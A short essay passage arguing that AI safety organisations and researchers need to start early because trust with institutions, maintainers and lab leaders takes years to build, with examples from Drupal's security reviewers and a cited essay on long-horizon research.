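Money can't quickly make someone a good judge of AI safety research or get a maintainer to trust a stranger. *We need unhobbled donors*, an essay on AI safety funding, says organizations ideally need years to build a record that policymakers, journalists and AI companies will trust, and that money given late is a poor substitute for that time.

This is a good reason to doubt that a last-minute effort would work, but it supports early spending. A new expert who starts in 2026 will have two years of practice by 2028, when someone just starting will have none. AI may give learners faster feedback, but it can't give an institution two years of experience with a person's honesty and judgment.

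Money can also buy more time from people who are already trusted. Drupal's reviewers didn't have to prove themselves to the security team because they already belonged to it. But each project has only a few such people, and some have other jobs they don't want to leave. Once they are working as many hours as they want to, more money won't buy more of their time, and the project has to start training their successors.

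People may need to build trust in research before AI takes it over. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* considers long-term safety research that people start now and AI agents finish in a couple of years. The agents will probably work on an idea only if a lab's leaders, or AI systems those leaders rely on, take it seriously. Researchers therefore need to make a credible case for the idea while people still decide what the agents work on.
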